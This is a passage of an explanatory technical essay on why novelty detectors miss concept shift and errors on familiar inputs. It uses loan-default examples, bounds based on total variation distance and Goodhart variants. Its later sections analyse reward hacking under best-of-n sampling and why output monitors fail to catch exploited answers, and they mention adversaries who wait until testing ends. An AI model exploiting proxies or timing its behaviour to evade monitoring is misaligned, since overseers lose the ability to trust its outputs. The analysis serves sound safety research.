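# Why novelty detection misses concept shift and familiar-looking errors

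## Covariate shift, concept shift and what a novelty score measures

Novelty detection recognises inputs that look unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Much of the recent literature calls it out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Engineers add a detector to a deployed model as a safeguard. The detector gives every new input a novelty score, and when the score is too high, the system raises an alarm, falls back on a safer routine or hands the case to a person. Unfamiliar inputs call for caution because models tend to perform worse on data unlike what they were trained on.

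However, a model can still be wrong about a familiar input. For example, a bank might use its past loans to predict which applicants will default. If a recession begins, next month's applicants may report much the same incomes and debts as last year's, but more of them will fail to repay. A detector that compares new applications with old ones will give the new ones low novelty scores.

### What can change between training and use

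In the loan case, the input x is the application form (income, debts, credit history, size of the loan) and the correct label y is whether the borrower later defaults. P(x) is the distribution of inputs, or how often each kind of form arrives. P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, which here means the share of applicants with a particular form who default or don't. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) equate P(y|x) with the task, since training aims to recover it.

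The joint distribution is P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x), and either factor can change. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution between training and use. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the same input now has a different correct label or value.

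One of their examples has a single input variable. In the training data, its values cluster around −2 and 2, and the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)), so nearly all inputs above zero are positive and nearly all inputs below zero are negative. Under covariate shift, the clusters move to −1 and 1 and the formula stays the same. Under concept shift, the clusters don't move, but the positive inputs are now those between −2 and 2. A classifier that learnt the old rule would then be wrong on about half of all inputs (those above 2 and those between −2 and 0), although a histogram of the inputs would look the same.

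In *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021) classify rising wages as covariate shift. They classify a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as concept shift, because the same borrower's risk may change. But rising wages can also involve concept shift. If prices rise too, a given salary buys less than it used to, and the default risk at that salary may well change.

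Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" only when P(x) stays fixed. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define "real concept drift" more broadly as any change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. Their example is a reader of property news who has bought a house and starts looking for a holiday destination. The incoming articles are the same as before, but different ones are relevant. The wider definition is more practical, with "pure concept shift" reserved for cases where the input distribution does not change at all. Those cases are the hardest for a novelty detector because the inputs alone contain no evidence of the change.

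Strictly speaking, concept shift applies only to inputs of a kind that the training data already covered. P(y|x) has no unique value for inputs that the training distribution never produces, so comparing the old rule with the new one is ill-defined there, as *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out.

Semantic shift, by contrast, occurs when inputs come from classes absent in training, such as a photograph of an aeroplane sent to a classifier of cats and dogs. Papers on image detection often call this concept shift. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) start from the definition by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, which requires P(x) to be equal in training and test data. They note that concept shift in images rarely occurs without a change in P(x), so they relax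 "equal" to "approximately equal". They then count CIFAR-100 as concept shift from CIFAR-10, two sets of small photographs with no classes in common. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "Concept/Semantic-shift" for the arrival of new classes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, classify concept shift under semantic shift but define it with P(x) fixed.

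The confusion matters because a picture of a fox is a new picture, which a good enough detector can flag. Catching "concept shift" in the image sense is therefore no evidence that a detector would catch a changed labelling rule.

| What changes | Name | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution of inputs; the rule from input to label stays the same | Covariate shift | Virtual drift, population drift, sampling shift, feature change |
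| The rule from input to label | Concept shift | Real concept drift, conditional change, functional relation change, class definition change |
| The frequency of each label; the inputs within each label stay the same | Prior probability shift | Label shift, target shift, global drift |
| New classes appear | Semantic shift | Concept shift (image papers), label shift (Hodge and colleagues) |

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the term covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Its usage has varied since, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined it as a change in P(y|x), the reverse of the usual meaning.

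### What the scores compute

A novelty score should rise as an input becomes less like the training data. Density scores come from a probability distribution fitted to the training inputs as a model of P(x), and inputs in low-density regions count as novel. These scores can be unreliable because deep generative models can assign higher likelihood to inputs unlike the training data than to ordinary ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier papers that report this finding.

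Distance scores measure how far an input x lies from the training examples, usually in a network's feature space, where x is represented by e(x), the list of numbers the network computes just before its final layer. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the mean feature vector μ of each class and the covariance matrix Σ of the training features. The novelty score is the smallest value of (e(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ) over all classes. The Σ⁻¹ term gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little.

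A detector can use low classifier confidence as a sign of novelty without any added components. The classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the detector raises an alarm when the largest, the maximum softmax probability, is small. Li and colleagues object that this measures doubt about which known label applies, not whether the input belongs to the training distribution. The detector can flag an ordinary input because it is ambiguous, and miss one from outside the training distribution because the classifier labels it confidently.

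Bayesian methods keep many candidate models and weight each by its fit to the training data. Posterior variance is the spread of the candidates' predictions at a given input. It measures epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which model is right, and it shrinks as training data accumulate.

Disagreement between models is a rougher way to estimate the same thing. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tend to agree on inputs near the training data and differ on inputs far from it. But agreement is reassuring only if the networks make independent errors. Networks trained on the same bad labels can all make the same error and so agree on a wrong answer.

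None of these calculations uses today's correct label. Confidence, variance and disagreement do depend on labels, but only on the old ones in the training set.

Turning a score into a detector requires a threshold, usually chosen to accept a stated share of ordinary inputs, often 95%. The other 5% are then false alarms. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that pass the same threshold. Papers that treat ordinary inputs as the positive class, as Tian and colleagues do, report the miss rate as a false positive rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random ordinary one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If the bad cases have the same distribution of scores as the ordinary ones, AUROC is 0.5 and the miss rate at the 95% setting is 95%.

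Li and colleagues found a similar failure with a new class. They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, because the network had not learnt features that separate dogs from cats. Better features could fix that, but no features of the input would help detect pure concept shift.

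AUROC is also used to compare whole batches. Qian and colleagues use a check called adversarial validation, in which they delete the label column, mark each row as old or new data, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the old forms from the new ones. It does not show whether defaults have changed, because the check leaves out the label column, which records them.

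### How a familiar input gets the wrong answer

A familiar-looking error is a wrong prediction, or an overvalued output, whose novelty score lies in the range normal for training data. The bank's model can make one because the labelling rule changed. Suppose that 4 in 100 applicants with a certain income and debt default before the recession, and 10 in 100 do during it (the figures are invented). The model still predicts 4%, which was correct when the bank fitted it. Something similar probably happened during the pandemic. In the survey behind the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, around 35% of banks reported that their models performed worse. The Bank of England mentions both changed data and concept drift as possible reasons, so the figure does not measure the effect of concept shift alone.

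Another possibility is that a variable that matters is not on the form. Call it z, and let it be whether the applicant's job is secure. All the model can learn is an average over z:

P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z|x)

Suppose applicants with secure jobs default at a rate of 2% and the rest at 20%, and 90% of the people who submit this same form have secure jobs. The best available estimate for all of them is 3.8%, which is far too low for the 10% without secure jobs, even in stable times. If layoffs then reduce the secure share to 50%, the default rate for the same form rises to 11%, although the rate within each group hasn't changed.

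The line between a changed rule and a missing variable depends partly on which variables are recorded. The layoffs are concept shift because the form leaves out job security. If the form included it, they would be covariate shift, and a detector could pick them up. Gama and colleagues note that "virtual drift" originally meant drift due to an incomplete representation of the data rather than a change in reality. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model that predicts loungewear sales for a given date fails once national lockdowns begin. The remedies for a missing variable and a changed rule differ, because a bank can sometimes start recording the missing variable.

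Finally, the training labels may have been wrong from the start. Suppose the bank counts a loan as good if the borrower pays on time for the first year. Loans that go bad in the second year then enter the training data as good ones, and the model learns to approve similar loans. Nothing has shifted, and the more such loans the archive holds, the more familiar the next one looks. Missing labels can cause similar errors. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, a problem known in credit scoring as reject inference. If loan officers approved applicants with risky-looking forms only when the interview went well, the archive will make such forms look safer than they are.

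First-year repayment is a proxy here, meaning a measurable score that people optimize in place of the value they care about. An optimizer is anything that selects or produces candidates to get a high proxy score, such as a training algorithm, a search procedure or a sales department. Proxy exploitation means raising the proxy score through the proxy's errors rather than by raising the true value. Researchers call proxy exploitation reward hacking when the proxy is the reward that a system learns from. Judging whether the optimizer's choices look familiar requires a reference distribution, which is the distribution of inputs or outputs before optimization.

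In the American subprime mortgage market, the optimizers were lenders. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied subprime loans that were issued from 1997 to 2006 and then securitized, or sold on to investors. As securitization spread, lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated high on the characteristics investors could see, even if unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives job security and upcoming expenses as examples of what personal contact would have revealed. In the working-paper version, Seru, Rajan and Vig (2015) report that a default model estimated in a period of low securitization systematically underpredicted defaults in a period of high securitization, among borrowers for whom unreported information is more valuable. This episode involved an unrecorded variable,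 a changed P(y|x) and an exploited proxy, so real cases are unlikely to sort neatly by cause.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions rather than how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs. They call detecting wrong predictions out-of-model-scope detection. Whether the input is familiar and whether the prediction is correct give four combinations, illustrated here with loan applicants.

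| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | No alarm, and no need for one: a typical applicant who repays as predicted | No alarm, although there should be one: a typical applicant whose risk rose with the recession |
| **Unfamiliar input** | False alarm: an applicant with an exceptional income who repays as predicted | Useful alarm: an applicant with a foreign credit history that the model misreads |

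An alarm on novelty misses errors on familiar inputs (the top right cell) and raises false alarms on unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly (the bottom left). Both cases occur in practice. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based aircraft landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors, since a model may generalise to unfamiliar samples and fail on familiar ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) observes that even the training set, which is familiar by definition, often contains samples that the classifier gets wrong. In experiments on popular datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that comparing monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs does not identify the best one for catching errors.

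Some novelty scores also flag errors on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues cite a test of 20 detection algorithms on classifiers trained with unreliable labels, in which many of the algorithms could not separate misclassified familiar inputs from foreign ones. This is a defect in a novelty detector, but it is modestly useful for finding errors. It helps with inputs that were already hard for the classifier, but not with a change in the labelling rule, because the old classifier gives the same inputs the same confidence as before.

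## Theory: why inputs alone cannot reveal changed labels

Researchers who study changing data streams have long known about this limit. Gama and colleagues describe real concept drift as "not visible from the input data distribution" and leave novelty detection out of their survey for that reason. The proof is a few lines long and covers all the novelty scores described so far. The limit can have exceptions only where the proof's assumptions fail.

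### The proof

An alarm takes an input x and either rings or stays silent. Let A be the set of inputs that make it ring. For the bank, A might contain every application form whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds the threshold. The engineers chose the model, the training data and the threshold before deployment, so whether a form belongs to A depends only on the form, not on whether the borrower later repays.

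Let P₀ be the distribution of inputs before a change and P₁ the distribution after it. The false-alarm rate is P₀(A), the share of ordinary inputs on which the alarm rings. The missed-detection rate is 1 − P₁(A), the share of inputs after the change on which it stays silent. Adding the two gives

false alarms + missed detections = 1 − [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

The bracket is the extra ringing that the change causes. The total variation distance TV(P₀, P₁) is the largest value that |P₁(A) − P₀(A)| can take for any set A whatsoever. The bracket can't exceed it, so

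false alarms + missed detections ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁)

Under pure concept shift, P₀ and P₁ are the same distribution, so the total variation distance between them is zero, and the false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to exactly 1 for every possible alarm. An alarm that rings on 5% of ordinary inputs therefore misses 95% of the inputs that arrive after the change, which is no better than ringing at random 5% of the time. If the input distribution also shifts slightly, an alarm can do slightly better. With a total variation distance of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it can catch at most 15% of the inputs that arrive after the change.

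The same argument works for a batch of inputs, with x standing for the whole batch. When inputs are independent, a larger batch makes any difference in P(x) easier to detect, so a month of applications can reveal a shift that no single form would. But if P(x) hasn't changed, a batch of a million forms is no better than one. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states the bound for batches of stocks. If δ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the batch, balanced accuracy can be at most ½(1 + δ). Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of ordinary batches that pass. When δ is zero, AUROC is exactly 0.5 for the mean score, the median, the spread or any other summary of the batch.

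Sanderink's paper is a single-author preprint, but its theorem combines two textbook results, and Sanderink claims no novelty for the basic limit. The theorem also covers monitors that accumulate evidence from day to day, provided the whole sequence of inputs keeps the same distribution. That condition is stricter than keeping P(x) the same for a single form. If similar forms start to arrive in clusters because one large employer is laying people off, a batch monitor could detect the clustering even though each kind of form is as common as before.

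Processing the inputs further doesn't help, because if the raw inputs have the same distribution before and after the labels change, so does anything computed from them. Processing can lose information but never add it. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton point out in *Failing Loudly* that software that compresses images into a few numbers maps many images to the same numbers, so a shift in the images can disappear when they are compressed.

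The proof does not settle whether a score can rank individual predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. In the one-variable example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the new rule makes the old classifier wrong for inputs above 2 and between −2 and 0. A distance score might happen to be higher in parts of those regions and so flag some of the errors. But it gave those inputs the same scores when the classifier was right about them, so it flags inputs no more often than it did before the rule changed.

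### Confidence, disagreement and posterior variance

The proof applies to any score computed only from the inputs and things the engineers fixed before deployment. Softmax confidence meets this condition because a frozen classifier always returns the same probabilities for the same x. Disagreement between networks also meets it, since five frozen networks give the same five predictions for a form whether its correct label today is "repays" or "defaults". Posterior variance does too, because it is calculated from x and the old training set.

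Disagreement between frozen models can't increase if the input distribution is unchanged, even if the rule that determines the labels has changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) suggests that when models that used to agree start to disagree, this may reveal a changed rule even though the input distribution appears unchanged. But disagreement would increase only if the inputs had moved in a way that the other monitors missed, or if somebody had retrained one of the models on newer labels. Sanderink lists disagreement between fixed predictors among the signals that remain at chance.

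Solozobov's experiment fits the stricter view. It used 1.37 million loans issued between 2008 and 2018 by the American lending platform Lending Club, and a simple model trained on the 2008 loans to predict default. Four monitors tracked the input features, the predicted scores, the model's confidence and the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible labels). Solozobov then flipped the default labels of up to 25% of the loans in each later year, which changed none of the four readings in any year. Because the monitors did not use the labels, any change would have meant a bug in the software, so Solozobov presents the experiment as a structural check. Neither this experiment nor Sanderink's test on relabelled photographs is independent evidence for the theorem.

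### A Gaussian-process example

Posterior variance is the least obvious of these cases, since the purpose of a Bayesian model is to report how uncertain it is. A Gaussian process makes the calculation explicit. It is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs before any data arrive. After training on n inputs with labels y and noise variance σ², the prediction at x has

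mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x,x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k is the vector of kernel values between x and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The labels y appear in the mean but not in the variance.

Suppose the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, and the training set contains a single input seen 99 times, with an average label of 1. Every entry of K and k is then 1, so the posterior variance at that input is 1 − 99/100 = 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The posterior mean is 99/100 = 0.99, slightly below the average label because the prior has the same effect as one more observation of 0.

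If the true value at this input changes from 1 to −1, the model still predicts 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the input and the formulas are the same. The error is now 1.99, nearly 20 standard deviations. For an input so far from the training data that its kernel values are practically zero, the model predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value there is 0.2, the error is only 0.2, but a detector based on the standard deviation would flag this prediction and pass the one that is off by 1.99.

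Training labels can affect the variance indirectly, because engineers usually fit the kernel's settings to them. One of these settings is the length-scale, the distance over which values stay correlated. Labels that vary sharply between nearby inputs lead to a short length-scale, and so to more variance in the gaps between training inputs. But the settings are constant after fitting, and the variance formula uses no deployment labels.

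Even new labels need not raise the variance. Suppose the engineers collect 99 labels after the change, with an average of −1, and add them to the old ones. The posterior mean falls to 0 and the posterior variance falls to 1/199, which gives a standard deviation of 0.07, but the prediction is still wrong by 1. Refitting the noise variance to all 198 labels would bring the standard deviation back up only to 0.1. Comparing the new labels with the old predictions would expose the problem, but the variance depends mainly on how many labels there are and very little on whether they conflict.

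### How a posterior becomes certain of a wrong answer

The model with 198 labels fails because each of its candidate functions assigns the input a single fixed value, while the true value changed. Statisticians call such a model misspecified because the true process is not among its candidates.

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed data. As observations accumulate, the ratio between two candidates' weights tends to grow exponentially in favour of the one that fits better on average. The posterior therefore concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if that candidate is a poor match. The weights must add up to 1, and none can go to the possibility that every candidate is wrong.

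For example, suppose a bank considers only two default rates for a certain kind of applicant, 5% and 20%, and initially treats them as equally likely. The true rate is 10%. After 100 loans with 10 defaults, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the 5% rate. After 1,000 loans with 100 defaults, they are about 9 million to 1. The posterior variance is then practically zero, but the forecast is half the true rate, and another thousand loans would make the bank more confident in it.

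A neural network can represent far more than two default rates, so this failure is avoidable. Errors from wrong training labels are harder to avoid. If the bank labels each loan only by whether it defaults in its first year, a flexible Bayesian model will estimate the first-year default rate accurately and with low variance. That low variance is not evidence that the first-year rate is close to the rate over the life of the loan.

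Sanderink notes that posterior variance leaves out misspecification and instead estimates excess risk, the gap between a model's expected error and the lowest error any model could achieve. The method trains a second model on the first one's errors on held-out data, so it can learn that the first model does badly on certain familiar inputs, which posterior variance may miss. But those errors come from past data. Once trained, the error predictor is another fixed function of x, so the total-variation bound applies to it too.

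### Learning and measuring accuracy without new labels

If inputs can't reveal a changed rule, they aren't enough to learn the new rule or to measure how badly the old model now performs. Research on domain adaptation studies the learning problem, in which a learner receives labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from a target distribution, and must produce a classifier that works on the target.

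Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) that this can fail even when the labelling rule never changes. In their construction, training inputs lie on a line at odd multiples of a small number ξ and all have the label 0, while target inputs lie at even multiples. No target input occurs in training, so a rule that labels them all 1 fits the training data as well as a rule that labels them all 0. The learner receives the same data in both cases and has to produce the same classifier. Its error rates on target inputs under the two rules add up to 1, so under one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More generally, for any learner and any sample size there is a labelling rule under which the error is at least ½ with probability at least ½.

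Formally this is covariate shift, because no input has changed its label. But every target input lies within ξ of a training input, and ξ can be arbitrarily small, so a distance score would treat the target inputs as familiar. Photographs almost never repeat pixel for pixel, so for them there is little practical difference between an old input with a new label and a very similar input with a different label.

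Ben-David and colleagues also identify what would be enough. For a given class of classifiers, an earlier result bounds how much any classifier's error can differ between source and target:

|target error − source error| ≤ d + λ

The term d is similar to the total variation distance, but restricted to sets of inputs on which two classifiers in the class disagree. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier in the class can achieve. Adaptation is possible when both are small. Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled data, but estimating λ requires target labels. Under pure concept shift d is zero, so whether adaptation is possible depends on λ.

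A popular remedy is to reweight the training examples so that their inputs resemble the target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can help or do harm, depending on target labels that the learner never receives. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The learner can only choose a threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, so this classifier labels them all 0. Reweighting gives priority to the training examples in that range, which have label 1, so the new classifier labels all target inputs 1. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if the labeling rule is unchanged, but raises it from zero to 100% if the labels in that range have flipped.

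*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a more cautious framework, testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner must either output a predictor with low error or reject the target sample. Rejection is useful when the target inputs look different from the training inputs, but the learner has no basis for it under pure concept shift because the inputs look the same.

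*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that measuring accuracy is in general no easier than learning a new rule, even though accuracy is a single number. Even someone who knew the source distribution and the target inputs perfectly could determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if that knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, fixed a unique P(y|x) for the target.

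A loan example with invented figures makes the same point as their two overlapping bell curves. Suppose 20% of borrowers default, and 80% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers report high debt on their applications. High-debt applications then make up 32% of the total. The next year they make up 50%. Under covariate shift, the default rate for each kind of application stays the same, at 50% for high debt and about 6% for low debt. The overall default rate therefore rises to 28%. Under label shift, the inputs within each label stay the same. Only an overall default rate of 50% would then produce that many high-debt applications. A model that predicts default for high debt and repayment for low debt would be wrong about 28% of applicants in the first case and 20% in the second. The applications are identical in both cases, so no method that reads only applications can be right about both.

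Garg and colleagues nonetheless propose a method for estimating accuracy on new inputs, Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled validation examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The share of new inputs above the same threshold then estimates the new accuracy. In tests on image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The shifts in those tests included corrupted images, newly collected versions of old datasets and new subpopulations. Corrupting an image does not change its correct label, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still labelled "dog". Under pure concept shift, the share above the threshold stays the same, so the method returns the old accuracy. In the one-variable example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, its estimate would stay near 100% while the true accuracy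 fell to about half.

### When inputs do carry information about labels

The proof does not apply when P(x) changes together with P(y|x), which may be common. Gama and colleagues note that different types of drift can occur together. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) call a change in both distributions "mixture drift" and count it among the kinds that a monitor can detect without labels. For example, a recession that raises default rates may also bring in applicants with smaller savings, and a detector could detect the change in savings.

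Even then, the alarm responds to the inputs. Solozobov added random noise to borrowers' incomes and debts in two versions of the data, and in one version also flipped between 2% and 20% of the default labels. All the readings were identical in the two versions. An alarm is therefore a good reason to check some labels, but its size does not show how many of them have changed. If the bank has learnt from harmless shifts to ignore small alarms, it may ignore this one as well.

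Assumptions can also link the inputs to the labels. In the loan example, the default rate among high-debt applicants rises from 50% to 80% under label shift. This is concept shift in the broad sense, because P(y|x) has changed. But someone who knows that only the frequency of defaults can have changed could work out the new rate from the applications alone. Rabanser and colleagues describe an earlier method that needs only the classifier's predictions. The classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often it predicts each label for each true label, must be invertible, so that any change in label frequencies also changes the frequencies of the predicted labels.

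Assumptions of this kind can also make unlabelled data useful for learning. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, presents settings in which a large unlabelled target sample reduces the number of labelled source examples a learner needs. But the unlabelled data can't show which assumption is true, so the reason for believing one has to come from knowledge of how the data arise. Label shift is fairly plausible in medicine, where a disease causes symptoms and an epidemic can make the disease more common without changing those symptoms. It is harder to defend for loans, because the borrower's debts come before the default.

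None of these theorems show how often pure concept shift occurs. The total-variation bound describes what follows if the inputs stay the same, and the impossibility theorems concern the worst case, a labelling rule on which the learner fails. Real labelling rules may be much less difficult, so Average Thresholded Confidence can do well on benchmarks without contradicting the theorem in the paper that introduced it.

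Solozobov's data give some idea of how much the distribution of inputs moves on its own. In the Lending Club loans, before any tampering, the population stability index (a standard measure in banking of how far a distribution has moved) was above 0.5 for the input features in every year from 2009 onwards. Banks often treat 0.2 as a warning. In a set of online payments covering 182 days, Solozobov reports that the index stayed below 0.07. These figures don't show whether P(y|x) changed, but they suggest that it is unrealistic to assume a constant P(x) over a decade of lending and fairly accurate to assume one over a few months of payments. A detector that judges one input at a time does poorly even when P(x) is only approximately constant. If the total variation distance between the old and new P(x) is 0.02 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the detector would flag at most 7% of the inputs that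 arrive after the change.

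## Theory: how an optimizer can exploit a proxy on familiar inputs

A proxy can fail even when nothing in the world has changed, if somebody selects for its errors. Suppose the bank pays brokers for every applicant its default model rates as safe. Before, the model rated some ordinary applicants too harshly and others too leniently. Now the brokers talk to many people and bring in those with the best ratings, so the lenient mistakes accumulate in the bank's loan book. Each of these applicants may look like thousands of others in the training data.

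Goodhart's law is the usual name for this pattern, in which a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimize the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. A novelty detector can help more with the mechanisms that push an optimizer more strongly towards unfamiliar inputs.

### Which Goodhart failures look familiar

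Regressional failures come from noise. In the simplest model, the proxy M equals the true value G plus an independent, normally distributed error. If G and the error both have mean 0 and variance 1, a candidate with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true value of only 1.5, and the other half of its score is, on average, error. Selecting on M still raises G, but by less than the scores suggest. The error may not be visible in the input. If the bank's score includes an interviewer's rating, some of the top applicants scored well because they met a generous interviewer, and the rest of their forms look like anyone else's.

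Extremal failures occur when the proxy reaches values at which its old relationship to the true value breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. A loan-default model fitted to incomes below $200,000 may likewise be wrong about an applicant who earns $2 million. Novelty detectors suit this case well, because the same change that makes the proxy fail also moves the input away from the training data. They can still miss the failure if nobody records the variable with the extreme value.

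Causal failures occur when an intervention on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the measure without adding to what the pupils know. Similarly, a broker can tell applicants to move their credit-card debt to a relative's card before they apply. Suppose applicants with low debt default at a rate of 4% and applicants with high debt at 20%, and moving the debt doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. If coached applicants come to make up a quarter of those reporting low debt, that group's default rate rises to 8%. P(y|x) has doubled for low-debt forms, which is concept shift caused by the optimizer. High-debt forms also become less common, but each coached form looks like an ordinary low-debt form.

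Adversarial failures involve an agent with its own goals, and they can work through any of the other three mechanisms. A broker who earns the most on expensive loans can submit only the expensive loans that the model overrates. Loan price and model error may be unrelated across all applicants, but this selection makes them correlated among approved loans. None of the applications is falsified or unusual. A detector could catch a broker who invents incomes that hardly anyone earns, but an agent who knows about the detector has a reason to stay within its threshold.

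| Variant | How the proxy fails | Do the chosen inputs look familiar? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection favours lucky errors | Often, since the luck may leave no trace in the input |
| Extremal | The proxy leaves the range where it was accurate | Usually not |
| Causal | An intervention raises the proxy but not the goal | Often one by one, though the mix of inputs may shift |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the proxy | Either, depending on the agent's method and knowledge |

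*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, suggests a rule of thumb for the order in which these failures appear as optimization gets stronger: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If that is right, the failures that can leave inputs looking ordinary start before the ones a novelty detector catches most easily. The overview adds that adversarial failures are especially hard to observe early on, partly because adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over.

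### The best of 100 ordinary outputs

Best-of-n sampling is the clearest example of how selection can exploit a proxy without leaving the reference distribution. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. The reward model is the proxy, and the language model's usual answers are the reference distribution.

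Suppose 1% of ordinary answers contain a flaw that the reward model overrates so much that any flawed answer outscores every sound one. The system returns a sound answer only if all n candidates are sound, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. For n = 100, the chance of returning a flawed answer is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

With 10 candidates the chance is 9.6%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The language model stays the same, and it wrote every answer the system returns in the usual way.

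The result depends on how strongly the proxy overrates the flaw. If sound answers have normally distributed scores and the flaw adds only two standard deviations to an answer's score, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has the flaw about 27% of the time, which is still 27 times the ordinary rate.

Suppose a novelty detector with the usual threshold checks each answer before it goes out. If the novelty score is independent of both the flaw and the reward, the detector flags 5% of the selected answers, the same rate as for other answers. Out of 100 questions, about 63 get a flawed answer. The detector flags about three of those and misses the other 60, which are familiar-looking errors.

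The detector would do better if the flaw made answers look unusual. If the flawed 1% were all among the 5% of ordinary answers that the threshold rejects, the detector would catch every one. Best-of-n sampling ensures that the language model could have written the answer, but the answer may still be atypical. How often exploited answers look typical has to be measured.

### Alarms on single outputs and tests on whole batches

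Engineers could compare a thousand selected answers with a thousand ordinary ones instead of checking answers one at a time. If the flaw is visible in the text, its rise from 1% to 63% would be obvious. The proof for input-only alarms doesn't rule out this method, because selection has changed the distribution of the outputs.

But selection changes the distribution just as much when the proxy is right. Suppose the 1% of answers that the reward model ranks highest are excellent instead of flawed. Excellent answers then rise from 1% to 63% of the batch, and the test detects an equally strong shift. Without information about which answers are good, the detector can't distinguish the two cases.

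Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives bounds that make this precise. The total variation distance between the best-of-n outputs and the reference outputs is at most

(1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1))

This equals 0.25 for n = 2 and 0.945 for n = 100. The distance reaches the bound when scores vary continuously, and it comes close when each output is very improbable, which is usually true of long answers. The formula depends on n but not on what the reward measures, so in those cases a perfect reward model and a worthless one move the outputs about equally far.

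The most sensitive alarm for best-of-n selection is the proxy score itself. For n = 100, an alarm that flags the top 4.5% of ordinary scores would flag about 99% of the selected outputs, whether they are excellent or flawed. It would show that someone had selected the outputs for their score, which the engineers who set up the system already know.

That information is more valuable when nobody has announced the selection. If applications start to cluster just above the bank's approval threshold, a batch test can reveal that brokers have learnt how the model works. The bank would still need repayment records to tell whether the brokers are finding better borrowers or exploiting the model.

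### Bounding the harm with a density ratio

Selection can still come with a guarantee that covers familiar and unfamiliar errors alike. Let h(y) be the harm done by output y, which is never negative, and let the policy π be the distribution of outputs after optimization. If no output is more than C times as likely under π as under the reference distribution, then

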